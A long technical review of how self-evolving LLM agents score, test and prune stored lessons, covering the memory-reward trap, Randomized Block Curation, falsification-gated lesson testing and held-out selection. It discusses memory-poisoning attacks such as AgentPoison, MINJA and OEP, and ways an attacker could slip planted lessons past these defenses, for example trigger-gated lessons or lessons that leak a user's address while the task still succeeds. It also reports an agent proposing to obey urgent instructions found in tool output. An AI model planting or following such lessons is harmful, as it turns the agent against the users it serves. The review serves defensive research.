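In the example of bad advice on easy tasks, the operator's only mistake is to ignore the baseline. Someone who knew that the agent succeeds 90% of the time without the lesson could subtract that from 70% and see a loss of 20 points. Attribution bias causes a different failure, which Yang and colleagues call the memory-reward trap. A lesson is in the trap if:

θ ≤ 0 and μ − v₀ > 0

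Such a lesson is useless or harmful, but its raw return is higher than the no-lesson baseline, so it still looks helpful after the baseline is subtracted.

This can happen when retrieval favors easy tasks. Suppose half of the agent's errands are easy, with 90% success, and half are hard, with 30%, so the baseline is 60%. A bad lesson lowers success by 10 points on both kinds. Retrieval happens to select the lesson mostly for easy errands, which make up 90% of the tasks that use it. Its raw return is then:

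0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The lesson lowers the agent's success rate by 10 points. Without it, the agent would succeed 84% of the time on the same mix of errands, which are mostly easy. The lesson seems to add 14 points when compared with the overall baseline because that baseline covers a harder mix.

A good lesson in the same prompt can cause the same error, because the software credits every retrieved item with the full result of the task. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent failed to process some log files and stored its own diagnosis of the failure. It later retrieved that diagnosis as the fourth-ranked item for a similar task and succeeded. The diagnosis's score rose along with those of the other retrieved items, although nobody had checked whether it was right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that RoMeRL does not fully solve credit assignment.

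If a higher score makes a lesson more likely to be retrieved, one that gets undeserved credit will appear in more prompts and can gain still more undeserved credit.

### A stress test with emptied entries

RoMeRL keeps fewer items. For each task, it stores at most four records, each in its own slot: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the latest failure, and the failed attempt with the highest score. New records replace old ones in these slots, so each slot's score is based on more results.

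To test this, Yang and colleagues emptied 10% of the entries from the first round. Each kept its title, so it could still be retrieved, but lost the action or reflection that made it useful. The agents then worked through ten rounds of the operating-system tasks. One version of MemRL also used extra exploration, a bonus that makes entries with few results so far more likely to be retrieved.

| System | Success in round 10 | Times an emptied entry's score went up, on average | Emptied entries in the final store |
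|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with exploration | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

The share of emptied entries in MemRL's store fell from 10% to about 1%, but growth of the store alone would produce almost exactly that drop. Yang and colleagues don't give the store's size in this test, so this is an estimate. If MemRL added one entry per task in each round and deleted nothing, 50 emptied entries among the first 500 would become 50 among 5,000, or 1.0%. The reported 1.02% would be 51 entries, and the extra one could be a copy, since the researchers saw retrieved empty entries lead to new entries with the same gap. MemRL's total of about 45,000 stored items across the benchmarks is also close to one per task per round.

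On this reading, MemRL's scores removed none of the bad entries. With exploration, the number of bad entries rose to about 60. This fits the paper's argument that trying more items gives useless ones more chances to be credited for a success.

RoMeRL did remove entries. Its store has at most four slots for each of 500 tasks, so 0.15% of it is at most three entries. But the removal may have had little to do with scores. Yang and colleagues attribute it to replacement, which overwrote most of the emptied entries within three rounds, and RoMeRL fills three of the four slots by outcome, efficiency or time. The team also built a version of MemRL limited to four items per task but did not put it through the stress test, so it remains possible that any strict limit on size would have worked as well.

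The emptied entries lowered success rates modestly, by about 1.6 points for MemRL and 0.4 for RoMeRL. Without them, in the main experiments, the rates were 80.8% and 82.4%. The count of score increases also doesn't establish that the entries were in the trap as defined above, because an entry's score can rise after any successful task, whether or not the success rate with that entry is above the no-lesson baseline.

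Most importantly, the test involved noise but no attacker. Almost any real record is better than an empty entry, which gives the agent nothing to follow. An attacker can write a planted record to look like a short, successful attempt, which is what one of RoMeRL's slots favors. The planted record would also inherit the score of the record it replaced, because RoMeRL starts each new record at the slot's current score. Later results would correct this score, but only toward the new record's raw return.

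The paper's model shows how much the share of bad slots depends on replacing them. If a clean slot goes bad with probability γ in each round, and a bad slot becomes clean again with probability λ, the long-run share of bad slots is at most γ/(γ + λ). When γ is 2%, this limit is about 6% if λ is 30%, but 50% if λ is 2%. Yang and colleagues did not measure either probability. Doing so would require knowing which records actually caused harm.

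### Letting unused items fade

Some systems lower an item's influence when the agent stops using it. Xiong and colleagues tested a simple version that deleted records the agent had rarely or never retrieved during the last 200 or 300 tasks. This made the stores 60% to 85% smaller and changed performance by less than 2 points. This method could remove a dormant planted record if no request triggered it in that time, but it would also delete a good lesson for a task that comes up twice a year.

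*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) combines fading with scores for success. The system arranges the history of one long task as a tree of subtasks and actions. Successful actions get a score of 0.75 and failed ones get 0.30. Before each step, a language model selects items for the prompt, taking their scores into account. If the model passes over an available item, the software multiplies that item's score by ρᵐ, where ρ is at most 1 and m is the number of times in a row the model has passed over the item, up to a fixed maximum. Choosing the item resets m to zero.

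If ρ were 0.9, a value made up for illustration, a successful item's score would fall from 0.75 to about 0.40 after three misses in a row. The score falls because the model chooses other items, and that choice may have nothing to do with whether the item is true.

The system also briefly summarizes finished branches of the tree and sets aside branches with very low scores. Dao and colleagues tested it on 100 scenarios containing 1,118 memories, 409 of them planted. Attack success here is the share of critical reasoning steps that the planted material compromised.

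| Memory system | Attack success | Planted items still available for prompts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in every prompt | 99.5% | 100% | 18.3% |
| Tree without scores | 63.1% | 0.9% | 43.1% |
| Scores, but no folding or setting aside | 60.1% | 100% | 45.1% |
| Scores and folding, but whole branches in the prompt | 68.0% | 0.9% | 39.3% |
| Full system | 41.9% | 0.9% | 57.5% |

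Scores seem to help, since adding them to the tree lowered attack success from 63.1% to 41.9%. But it was folding that made planted items unavailable. With folding and no scores, only 0.9% of planted items remained available, whereas with scores and no folding, all of them did. This measure counts only the original items, so it would miss a summary that repeats a planted claim.

These scenarios may not have used a language model. Dao and colleagues don't name one, and the reported latencies are at most about 0.1 milliseconds, far too short for a model call. The timings may cover only the bookkeeping, or the test may have been a simulation. In the main experiments, the system started a new tree for each question, so those experiments provide no evidence about lessons carried from one task to another.

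One case in the paper shows the limit of scoring by success. An agent looking for a paper's authors opens an unofficial copy of the page, which lists a single invented author. Because the page loads and returns an answer, the software records a success and gives the false claim a score of 0.75, the same as the true author list. The agent then has to find the official list and prefer it. Dao and colleagues say that their scores estimate usefulness in operation and do not measure truth.

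### Combining task success with signs of tampering

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a memory-repair method that adds a second kind of evidence. DREAM gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the record's similarity score by that weight during retrieval. It lowers a suspicious record's weight until other records outrank it, rather than deleting the record.

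One signal comes from a test that doesn't use task results. The software adds small random changes to each record's embedding, then measures how far the embedding moves and how distinct it remains from the store's average. It flags records whose combined score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would flag about 21% of records even in a clean store, so DREAM needs some way to tell which flagged records are harmless.

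That is partly the job of the other signal, c, a running average of the credit a record earns from successful tasks. Let s be how suspicious the record looks, from 0 to 1. On each pass, the weight of a record due for fading changes as follows:

λ = λ₀(1 + k·s)(1 − c)

w ← w × exp(−λ)

In this formula, λ is the rate of fading, and λ₀ and k are settings. With the values for EHRAgent (λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10), a fully suspicious record keeps about 1% of its weight after one pass if it has no credit, and 41% if its credit score is 0.8. A history of successful tasks therefore partly protects even a suspicious record.

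The software divides the credit for a successful task according to how closely each record matched the request, which is a poor measure of how much each record helped. An attacker who makes a planted record the closest match also gives it the largest share of the credit.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM against the attacks AgentPoison, which needs write access to the store, and MINJA, which does not. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-5.4-mini. In these tests, the ReAct agent answers general-knowledge questions by alternating between reasoning and using tools.

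| Agent and data | AgentPoison: no defense, then DREAM | MINJA: no defense, then DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, first hospital database | 100%, then 2.1% | 90.7%, then 1.6% |
| EHRAgent, second hospital database | 100%, then 0% | 63.4%, then 0% |
| ReAct | 60.0%, then 0% | 90.8%, then 12.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary requests also rose in all six comparisons, for example from 70.8% to 85.0% on the first hospital database under AgentPoison. These are among the best published results for a defense that repairs the store itself. A language model that screened retrieved memories did better against MINJA on ReAct, however, reducing the attack's success rate to 0%, compared with 12.0% for DREAM.

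Most of the protection seems to come from the embedding test. When Liu and colleagues disabled the test on the first hospital database by setting the random changes to zero, AgentPoison succeeded 99.5% of the time, even though the system still included feedback from task success. That feedback may help preserve good records.

The embedding test also has weaknesses. It needed much larger random changes for ReAct (0.30) than for EHRAgent (0.05), and ReAct's results were sensitive to the size of these changes. An operator who doesn't know what the attack looks like would find it hard to choose the right size. With a different retrieval method, AgentPoison still affected ReAct's reasoning in 34% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and 75% with Claude Haiku 4.5, although it rarely changed the final result.

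Liu and colleagues also accept that an attacker who knew about the test could design records to pass it. They consider this unlikely because published attacks assume less knowledge, but the test is now public too, so attackers could learn about it. The test is also unlikely to flag a wrong lesson that the agent wrote itself in its usual words, because such a lesson probably has an ordinary embedding.

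### What scoring needs in order to work

Scoring works best on lessons that the agent uses often. If retrieval selects a lesson for one task in fifty, the 11 retrievals in the favorable example take about 550 tasks. After ten rounds, 44.9% of MemRL's items had never received a result, and the average item had received about five. A planted lesson aimed at one rare request may do its damage the first time the agent retrieves it, before its score can change. Exploration would produce results sooner, but on live work it would expose more users to doubtful lessons.

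Scoring can detect a harmful lesson only if the harm also appears in the task's result. A lesson that makes the agent fail an errand will get a lower score if the feedback is accurate, but one that makes the agent finish the errand and then send $10 to a stranger can earn a high score while serving an attacker.

The operator then needs a baseline for the same kind of task. The agent's overall success rate isn't a fair baseline, because retrieval gives different lessons different mixes of easy and hard tasks. A fair one requires extra runs. By the approximation used earlier for test sizes, telling 70% success from 90% requires about 59 tasks with the lesson and 59 without it. The 11 retrievals in the favorable example were enough only because the rule made an easier comparison, between the score and a fixed threshold.

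Finally, the software has to separate one lesson's effect from another's. In a playbook, every lesson is in every prompt, so each task's result counts equally for all of them. Two lessons added at the same time will always have identical scores, even if one causes failures and the other prevents them. Retrieval helps only if it sometimes selects one lesson without the other. Otherwise, the operator has to separate them, for instance by leaving lessons out at random and comparing the results.

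## Measuring a lesson's effect with controlled tests

A running score records how tasks went when the agent read a lesson, but not how the same tasks would have gone without it. A controlled test runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the lesson and compares the results. The Venmo lesson's score of 0.7 looked good, but a controlled test would show that the lesson caused a 20-point loss.

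This works only if the tasks with the lesson are as hard, on average, as the tasks without it.

### Comparing sessions without randomization

An agent that has worked for months has already done many tasks with and without each lesson, and these can be compared. *130 Lessons, Then We Deleted Six* (Bob, 2026) describes a coding agent whose software does this. The software adds a lesson to the prompt when certain keywords appear, and a grader scores each session afterwards. For each lesson, the software compares the average grade of sessions that had it with the average of those that didn't. Bob calls this leave-one-out analysis, although the software doesn't deliberately leave any lesson out.

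In March 2026, the software archived six of about 130 lessons. Each had a negative difference, at least ten sessions and a p-value below 0.10, meaning that a lesson with no effect would show a difference that large less than 10% of the time. That is a loose standard for so many lessons. If none of the 130 had any effect, a two-sided test at this level would flag about 13, and six or seven would look harmful, so chance alone could have produced the six that were archived. The blog gives sensible reasons for the removals, such as keywords that matched in irrelevant sessions, so some were probably right.

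A bigger problem is confounding, where something else affects both whether a lesson appears and how the session goes. In *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful* (2026), Bob reports that sessions with a lesson on resolving conflicting code edits scored 0.203 lower than other sessions (p = 0.019). The lesson appeared in sessions that already had such a conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary sessions score 0.70, and sessions with a conflict score 0.45 without the lesson and 0.50 with it. The lesson raises scores by 0.05, but comparing 0.50 with the roughly 0.70 of other sessions makes it look like a loss of about 0.20.

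Another post, *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, describes 16 lessons that the analysis flagged as harmful, some with p-values below 0.001. Almost all looked harmful only because they had appeared in harder kinds of session. By April the count had risen to 23, and *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2* (2026) reports that only two remained once the software checked for this effect. The software did not yet have that check when the six lessons were archived in March. More data would not have helped, since a larger sample only makes a confounded difference look more certain.

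Accounting for session type corrects only for a difference somebody has noticed and recorded. If the software decides at random whether a matching lesson enters the prompt, the sessions with and without the lesson will be alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody recorded.

### Randomized Block Curation

Pham and colleagues turned this idea into a full procedure, which they call Randomized Block Curation. It uses practice tasks, which have an observable result and are separate from the agent's real work. With their settings, the steps are:

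1. Let the agent write three playbooks from the same training tasks, taken in different orders.
2. Compute an embedding for each lesson and sort each playbook into eight blocks of similar lessons.
3. Run the agent on practice tasks. In every episode, flip a coin for each block to decide whether its lessons go into the prompt.
4. Estimate each block's effect from a regression of success on the coin flips.
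5. Keep the blocks with a positive estimate, best first, until the lessons fill 40% of the original playbook's length.
6. Compare the three curated playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook on fresh practice episodes, and serve whichever scores best.

A block's effect can depend on what else is in the prompt, so the procedure averages over the other blocks. Let T be a random selection of them, in which each block has an even chance of being included. The effect of block j is:

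θⱼ = E[V(T with j) − V(T)]

Suppose there are only two blocks, A and B, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time with neither, 45% with only A, 70% with only B and 60% with both. Adding A lowers the success rate by 15 points when B is absent and 10 when B is present, so A's average effect is −12.5 points. B's effect, calculated the same way, is +12.5 points.

The coin flips are independent of each other and of the task, so the average success of episodes with a block minus the average success of episodes without it is an unbiased estimate of θⱼ. Each episode counts toward all eight estimates. Leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

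The regression improves on a plain difference of averages by allowing for how hard each task is. It chooses the values that minimize:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − α(xᵢ) − Σⱼ zᵢⱼθⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the score in episode i, zᵢⱼ is 1 if that episode included block j and 0 otherwise, and α(xᵢ) is a separate baseline for each task. The last term shrinks all the estimates toward zero by about the same factor. This does little harm because the procedure uses only their signs and order.

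The comparison in the last step covers cases that the block estimates can miss. When some blocks help only in combination, the whole playbook may be better than the curated one. Every playbook might also be harmful, and then the agent should work without one.

This test selects lessons by coin flip instead of retrieval, which also prevents the memory-reward trap, in which a harmful lesson looks good because retrieval selects it for easy tasks.

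### What the agent's own tags missed

Pham and colleagues compared ACE's helpful and harmful tags with the measured effects. The tags failed most clearly in the AppWorld setting where success was 69.6 points lower with one playbook than with none. The block with the rule to always pass an answer lowered success by 31.8 points, although the model had tagged it helpful 123 times and never harmful.

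The next table shows the most harmful block in each of the four settings where the first playbook did harm. On AppWorld, the model had seen only whether each task passed.

| Model and benchmark | Effect of the block, in points | Lessons in it | Helpful tags | Harmful tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | −31.8 | 14 | 457 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | −24.0 | 19 | 710 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | −12.8 | 10 | 133 | 586 |
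| Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld | −5.2 | 15 | 271 | 920 |

The two larger models were badly wrong about these blocks, while the smallest was mostly right. All three AppWorld blocks contained rules about giving an answer when the task ends. Every task reaches that step, so such a rule can get a tag in every episode. The model's input shows that the agent followed the rule, but includes no similar episode without it for comparison. The WebShop rules instead led the agent to check a product again or give up on it, so it bought less often.

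Across 81 blocks, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effects was only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the gap comes from noise in the measured effects, which would exist even if the tags were perfect. But noise can't explain hundreds of helpful tags on a block that lowers performance by 24 or 32 points.

Cutting the playbook according to the tags therefore left most of the harm. In three of those four settings, the agent scored more than 5 points lower with the shortened playbook than with no playbook. Pham and colleagues also gave the tags an advantage by using whichever of eight tag-based rules scored best on the evaluation tasks. Tags then beat measured blocks in three of nine settings, most clearly on AppWorld with the smallest model (41.3 against 22.2). Over all nine settings, however, measured blocks averaged 59.7 and tags 46.1.

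### How much comes from removing lessons

Pham and colleagues tested the procedure in 19 settings, 11 with ACE and 8 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. The scores are average task success out of 100.

| What the agent reads | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the agent's own judgement | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
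| One playbook, curated | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| One playbook, whole or none | 62.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| One playbook, curated, whole or none | 63.1 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| Three playbooks, best whole one or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Three playbooks, best curated or whole one, or none | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

The full procedure scores 66.9, compared with 55.5 for serving the whole playbook and 53.8 for letting the agent choose lessons. The 66.9 includes cases where the procedure served a whole playbook or none, and most of the gain comes from choosing between those options. Growing three playbooks and serving the best whole one, or none, scores 66.4, so removing blocks adds half a point on average.

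The rows for one playbook apply to an operator who already has a store and can't grow two more. Testing the whole playbook against no playbook raises the average from 55.5 to 62.1, and adding the block test raises it to 62.9. Most of the gain comes from the first test, so it is the one to run first.

Curation did not improve Dynamic Cheatsheet's results, with a curated cheatsheet scoring 61.1 and the whole one 61.3. Pham and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole sheet makes its lessons harder to separate. The final comparison chose a whole cheatsheet in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, it chose a curated one that scored 80.4, while the best whole one would have scored 83.7. With ACE, the full procedure made the same choice as the version without curation in five of 11 settings and did better in five of the other six.

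Removing blocks helped most when a playbook was harmful overall but contained something useful. On WebShop with the smallest model, all three whole playbooks lowered the score, so an operator choosing among them would do best to switch memory off, which scored 43.8. A curated playbook, with some blocks removed, scored 49.6.

This may happen more often as playbooks grow. In another test, ACE kept adding lessons for up to ten passes through the training tasks. On AppWorld with Qwen3.8-27B, even when the model could see each test result, the whole playbooks averaged 46.6, compared with 78.4 without a playbook. The curated playbook scored 84.9 with 31% of the text. Across nine such settings, the full procedure scored an average of 3.1 points higher than the version without curation.

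### What the test costs

Let σ be the standard deviation of an episode's score once the task is fixed. After n episodes, the variance of each block's estimated effect is about:

4σ²/n

For pass-or-fail results, σ is at most 0.5, which makes the variance 1/n. Detecting an effect of size d with 80% power at the 5% level then takes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4σ²/d² = 7.84/d²

That gives about 780 episodes for an effect of 10 points and about 3,100 for 5 points, since halving the effect quadruples the number of episodes needed. These are worst-case figures, because results vary much less on tasks that the agent nearly always passes or fails.

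Pham and colleagues used 684 episodes on AppWorld and 600 on each of the other benchmarks, so by the same formula one round reliably detects only effects of about 11 points or more. The procedure doesn't wait for a significant result, however. It keeps any block with a positive estimate, subject to the length limit. With 684 episodes the standard error is at most 3.8 points, and the chance of getting the sign wrong depends on the true effect:

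| True effect of a harmful block | Chance that its estimate is positive |
|---|---|
| −10 points | less than 1% |
| −5 points | about 10% |
| −2 points | about 30% |

The same chances apply to wrongly dropping a helpful block. Mistakes are therefore most common when they do the least harm, which may be why smaller rounds also did fairly well. In nine settings, curated playbooks scored 10.8 points higher than no playbook after a full round, and 8.9 points higher when the estimates used a quarter of the episodes.

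Testing one existing AppWorld playbook takes 1,197 episodes: 684 for the blocks and 171 for each of the three final candidates. The full procedure takes about 4,600, including the episodes that grow the three playbooks. On average across the ACE settings, growing and testing three playbooks used 1,162 million tokens, compared with 227 million for growing one and using it whole. The agent then used 138,000 tokens per task with the shorter playbook, instead of 212,000. If every token costs the same, the savings would cover the extra spending after about 12,600 tasks.

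Using a language model instead of a program to check results would make testing possible on more kinds of task, but it didn't work when Pham and colleagues tried it on AppWorld. They had models estimate whether the agent had reached each task's goal, and tried several prompts and another model as the judge. Curation failed with every version in both of the settings they report.

The test also needs practice tasks on which the lesson could change the result. In *Why Coding Puzzles Can't Test Behavioral Lessons* (2026), Bob describes testing lessons about working habits on small coding puzzles. The agent solved every puzzle with or without the lesson, so the test did not show whether the lesson helped in real sessions.

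A less obvious mismatch seems to have affected Pham and colleagues' results. AppWorld's practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark than its evaluation tasks. In two AppWorld settings with Dynamic Cheatsheet, the procedure gave the agent a playbook that did worse than no playbook, by 4.5 points in one setting and 7.1 in the other. When the researchers chose among the candidates using tasks from the evaluation part, and scored the choice on other tasks from that part, the average for Dynamic Cheatsheet rose by 2.2 points.

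A mathematical guarantee limits how much worse the final choice can be than no playbook, but the limit is too loose to be much use at this scale. With seven candidates and 171 episodes each, it allows a loss of about 26 points. The guarantee also covers only tasks like the practice tasks.

### Why the test uses blocks

Measuring every lesson separately would be more useful, since the operator could then delete exactly the bad ones, but one lesson usually changes success by very little. If the 14 lessons in the worst AppWorld block contributed equally to its 31.8-point loss, each would lower success by 2.3 points, and detecting a drop that small would take about 15,000 episodes. One lesson may instead have caused the whole loss, but the operator would not know which one before testing.

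*Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives a measured example with stored skills instead of written lessons. Comparing results with and without one skill on 314 queries determined the skill's effect only to within about 0.04, but the agent had accepted a new version of its skill collection because the total score rose by 0.006. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so measuring an effect to within 0.006 would take about 14,000 queries. Pham and colleagues describe the study's score as retrieval similarity, not task success, so these figures are only a rough guide for lessons.

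The same study found that the value of its most useful skill fell sharply when a partner skill was missing. Duplicates cause the opposite problem, which matters for a wrong lesson that the agent has copied in new words. Suppose k lessons give the same bad advice, and any one of them is enough to lower success by g. Removing one makes a difference only if the others are also absent. If the software includes each lesson with probability ½, the measured effect of each copy is:

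−g/2ᵏ⁻¹

If there are four copies of a lesson that causes a 20-point loss, each copy appears to cause a loss of only 2.5 points. Grouping lessons by similarity tends to put the copies in one block, so the software leaves them all out together and measures the full 20-point loss.

The disadvantage is that deleting a block also deletes the good lessons in it. Removing the block that includes the Venmo line, for example, might also remove correct advice about reading payment histories. Pham and colleagues' procedure kept only 8% of the text of the most harmful Qwen3.8-27B playbook for which they report the length kept. The shortened playbook scored 81.0, compared with 78.4 for no playbook and 31.2 for the whole one, but some of the deleted text was probably useful.

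The procedure can also make the opposite error and keep a bad lesson. If the good lessons in a block add 12 points and a bad one subtracts 4, the block has an effect of +8, so the procedure keeps the whole block.

Using more blocks reduces both problems a little. In four settings that Pham and colleagues used for development, the average score was 45.9 with four blocks, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with 16. An operator could also split a harmful block in two and test the halves. If a single lesson caused a 31.8-point loss, about 80 episodes would show which half contained it, and repeating the split a few more times would isolate the lesson. This would keep the block's good lessons, but it would work less well if several lessons together caused the harm.

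### Whether it would remove a planted lesson

The agents in Pham and colleagues' experiments wrote all of their lessons themselves, so there is no direct evidence that the procedure removes lessons that an attacker planted.

The test should still remove some planted lessons. It does not depend on a lesson's wording or origin, so a planted lesson that lowers success on ordinary tasks should show up in the same way as a self-written one. For example, the OEP attack leads an agent to write over-general principles that cut its accuracy on grade-school math by more than half. An effect that large would be visible in well under 100 episodes.

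An attacker who knows about the test can evade it in several ways. The attacker can word a mildly harmful lesson like the agent's best ones, so that the software groups them together and the good lessons' benefit hides the harm. The attacker can also write a lesson that takes effect only under a trigger that the practice tasks don't contain, or could choose a goal that leaves the task score unchanged. Testing Randomized Block Curation on playbooks with planted lessons would be fairly easy, and would show how much of its protection extends to them.

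### Testing a lesson before storing it

The procedure above cleans up a playbook that the agent may already have used. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead test each lesson before it enters the store. They call the method Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution because it looks for cases that would prove the lesson wrong.

The agent first has to write the lesson in four parts: when it applies, what to do, what result to expect and how a program can check that result. The software then runs the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of cases:

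- eight target cases, where the lesson should help
- 16 boundary cases, chosen to expose a lesson that applies too widely, such as tasks that look similar but need different behavior
- 16 archived cases that the agent already solves

Let Δ(x) be the change in the agent's score on case x when it has the lesson. The software stores the lesson only if it meets all three conditions:

average of Δ(x) over target cases ≥ 0.03

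share of boundary cases that fail ≤ 0.05

average drop over archived cases ≤ 0.01

A boundary case fails if the score drops or the expected result doesn't appear. In the third condition, an improvement on one archived case can't cancel a drop on another.

If a lesson helps on the target cases but fails on others that a narrower condition would exclude, the software narrows the condition once and retests the lesson. One such lesson told the agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. It raised the score on target cases by 10.4 points but failed three of the 16 boundary cases, because it also applied to requests to cancel an event or create a second one. The narrower version applied only if exactly one event matched and the user wanted to change its time. It still raised the target score by 7.6 points and failed none of the boundary cases. Unlike deleting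 a block, narrowing the condition keeps the useful part of the lesson.

In one run, the software stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Of the lessons it rejected, 101 had met the condition on target cases but failed an average of 22.8% of the boundary cases. A test that measured only improvement on similar tasks would have accepted all 101.

Removing parts of the method shows which ones matter. A harmful update here is a stored lesson that lowers scores on tasks held back from the tests.

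| Version | Harmful updates | AppWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 78.8 |
| No archived cases | 8.1% | 76.9 |
| Language model as judge | 9.4% | 74.1 |
| No boundary cases | 10.6% | 75.8 |
| Lessons as free text, with no stated condition | 11.3% | 72.9 |

The last row supports asking the model when a lesson applies, an idea that came up earlier with the OEP attack. Leaving out that structure did more damage than leaving out any one set of cases.

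With only eight tests per lesson, targeted tests found roughly twice as many bad lessons as randomly chosen tests.

One rejected lesson came close to an attack. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in what an agent's tools return, the agent proposed following a tool's suggested action directly if the output seemed urgent or contained an apparent verification code. The lesson made some target tasks succeed, but it failed five of the 16 boundary cases, which included malicious instructions. This shows that the test can reject an unsafe lesson the agent drew itself, but not how often it would reject one that an attacker had designed to pass.

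The small number of cases limits how much a pass can prove. One failure out of 16 is 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows no failures. A lesson that would fail 10% of all such boundary cases still has a 19% chance of passing 16 of them. A good lesson can also fail by chance. Tang and colleagues repeat attempts to reduce noise where results vary, but repeating the same 16 cases doesn't test the lesson in other situations.

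Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The 104 stored lessons failed 1.3% of their boundary cases on average. That would be impossible if each lesson had 16 cases and had to pass them all, so that run presumably used more cases or a later evaluation. The overall rate of harmful updates is 3.6%, but the paper's breakdown by benchmark gives a higher rate for ten of the 14 benchmarks, reaching 13.1% on a test of long conversations. The breakdown may describe lessons at a different stage. The comparisons between versions of the method are more convincing than the exact rates.

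Testing at this level requires many attempts. Running forty cases with and without a lesson takes at least 80, and the agent may propose three lessons after each task, which raises the total to at least 240 per task. The experiments used about 841,000 checks but only 555,000 model calls. An agent task normally needs several calls, so many of the checks must have reused earlier runs or covered only part of a task. An operator who ran every case from the beginning should expect to make many more calls.

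### Accepting or rejecting a whole rewrite

Testing the entire store each time the agent rewrites it takes less computation. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) does this with a system called RSEA. The agent works through one set of tasks and rewrites all of its notes. The software then scores the new notes on held-out tasks, which the agent did not use to write them. The new notes replace the best version so far only if they score strictly higher. The first version is empty, so if no rewrite helps, the agent continues without notes. Pham and colleagues used this rule to choose among whole playbooks in the comparison that scored 66.4.

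On ALFWorld, RSEA raised success from 64.6% to 69.3%. On WebShop, every rewrite of its notes scored worse on the held-out tasks, so RSEA kept the notes empty. It scored 0.437 and the ordinary agent scored 0.429, but the difference is noise because both agents worked without notes. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which stored its rewrites without testing them on held-out tasks, fell to 0.136.

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the average WebShop score for all three models, but one of its three playbooks for the smallest model lowered success by 14 points. The same learning method can produce a good playbook in one run and a bad one in another, which is a reason to test each playbook rather than rely on the method's average.

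Nguyen and colleagues also ran RSEA on ALFWorld without held-out tasks, so the software chose notes by their score on the tasks used to write them. These notes scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the final test. Notes chosen with held-out tasks scored 67.3% on the same final test, so held-out selection made little difference on ALFWorld. The paper presents the 33-point gap between the first two scores as evidence that held-out selection prevents overfitting, but the gap shows only how misleading the first score was. The stronger evidence for held-out selection comes from WebShop.

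Nguyen and colleagues call the method "monotone-safe", meaning that a rewrite can't leave the agent worse off than with no notes. This is true only of the measured score on the held-out tasks. With a small set, a harmful rewrite can score higher by luck, and the chance of this grows with each new attempt. On ALFWorld, the tasks for writing and testing the notes came from a pool of only 30. RSEA scored below the ordinary agent on two other benchmarks, by one task out of 60 and one out of 30. Neither difference is strong evidence of harm, but tests that small could also miss real harm.

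Testing the whole rewrite also allows a bad lesson to get in with good ones, since only the total score counts. Later rewrites then have to outscore a version that contains the bad lesson. A rewrite that removes it should score higher, but a gain of only a few points may not show up on a small set of held-out tasks.

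## Wrong lessons that task results do not expose

A controlled test measures how a lesson changes the recorded score, so it can miss any harm that the score doesn't reflect. This can happen in four ways, shown here for an agent that runs a user's errands:

| What goes wrong | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| The score does not cover the harm | The agent pays the right bill, then sends the user's address to a stranger | A success |
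| The lesson rarely takes effect | The agent uses the wrong account, but only when the user sells a car | Normal results for months |
| The judge is wrong, or the result was luck | A model approves a payment request that went to the wrong people | A success that was really a failure |
| Someone has falsified the correct answers | The answer key for a practice task names the attacker's account | A failure whenever the agent pays the right person |

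### The task succeeds and the attacker still benefits

In MemoryDojo, the share of user tasks that succeeded hardly changed when agents with an ordinary history also carried out an attacker's goals. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, found a similar gap while building a defense. Their system, CURATOR, manages the memory of agents that run on small devices and share lessons with each other. Space is limited, so the software scores each stored item m and keeps the best ones that fit:

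ρ(m) = (V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m)

V is the item's estimated usefulness, H is its estimated risk, λ is the weight given to risk, and b is the item's size in bytes. H depends partly on where the item came from. It is higher if the item came from outside the agent and if it reads like an instruction.

The researchers planted four poisoned items and measured how often these steered the agent's answers to the attacker's chosen questions. They then removed parts of the score:

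| Version | Injection success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0% | 60.5% |
| No provenance | 75% | 60.4% |
| No risk term at all | 79% | 55.7% |
| Everything kept, no scoring | 75% | 52.8% |

Without provenance, injection success stayed near 80% as the researchers varied the number of planted items. Removing provenance changed task accuracy by only 0.1 points, so an operator who chose between the versions with and without provenance by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the safe one.

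V measures how consistently the agent gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. It does not use task results, so the experiment does not directly test outcome feedback. A score based on real results might have penalized some of the planted items, so the nearly identical accuracy figures are better evidence of the problem than V's failure.

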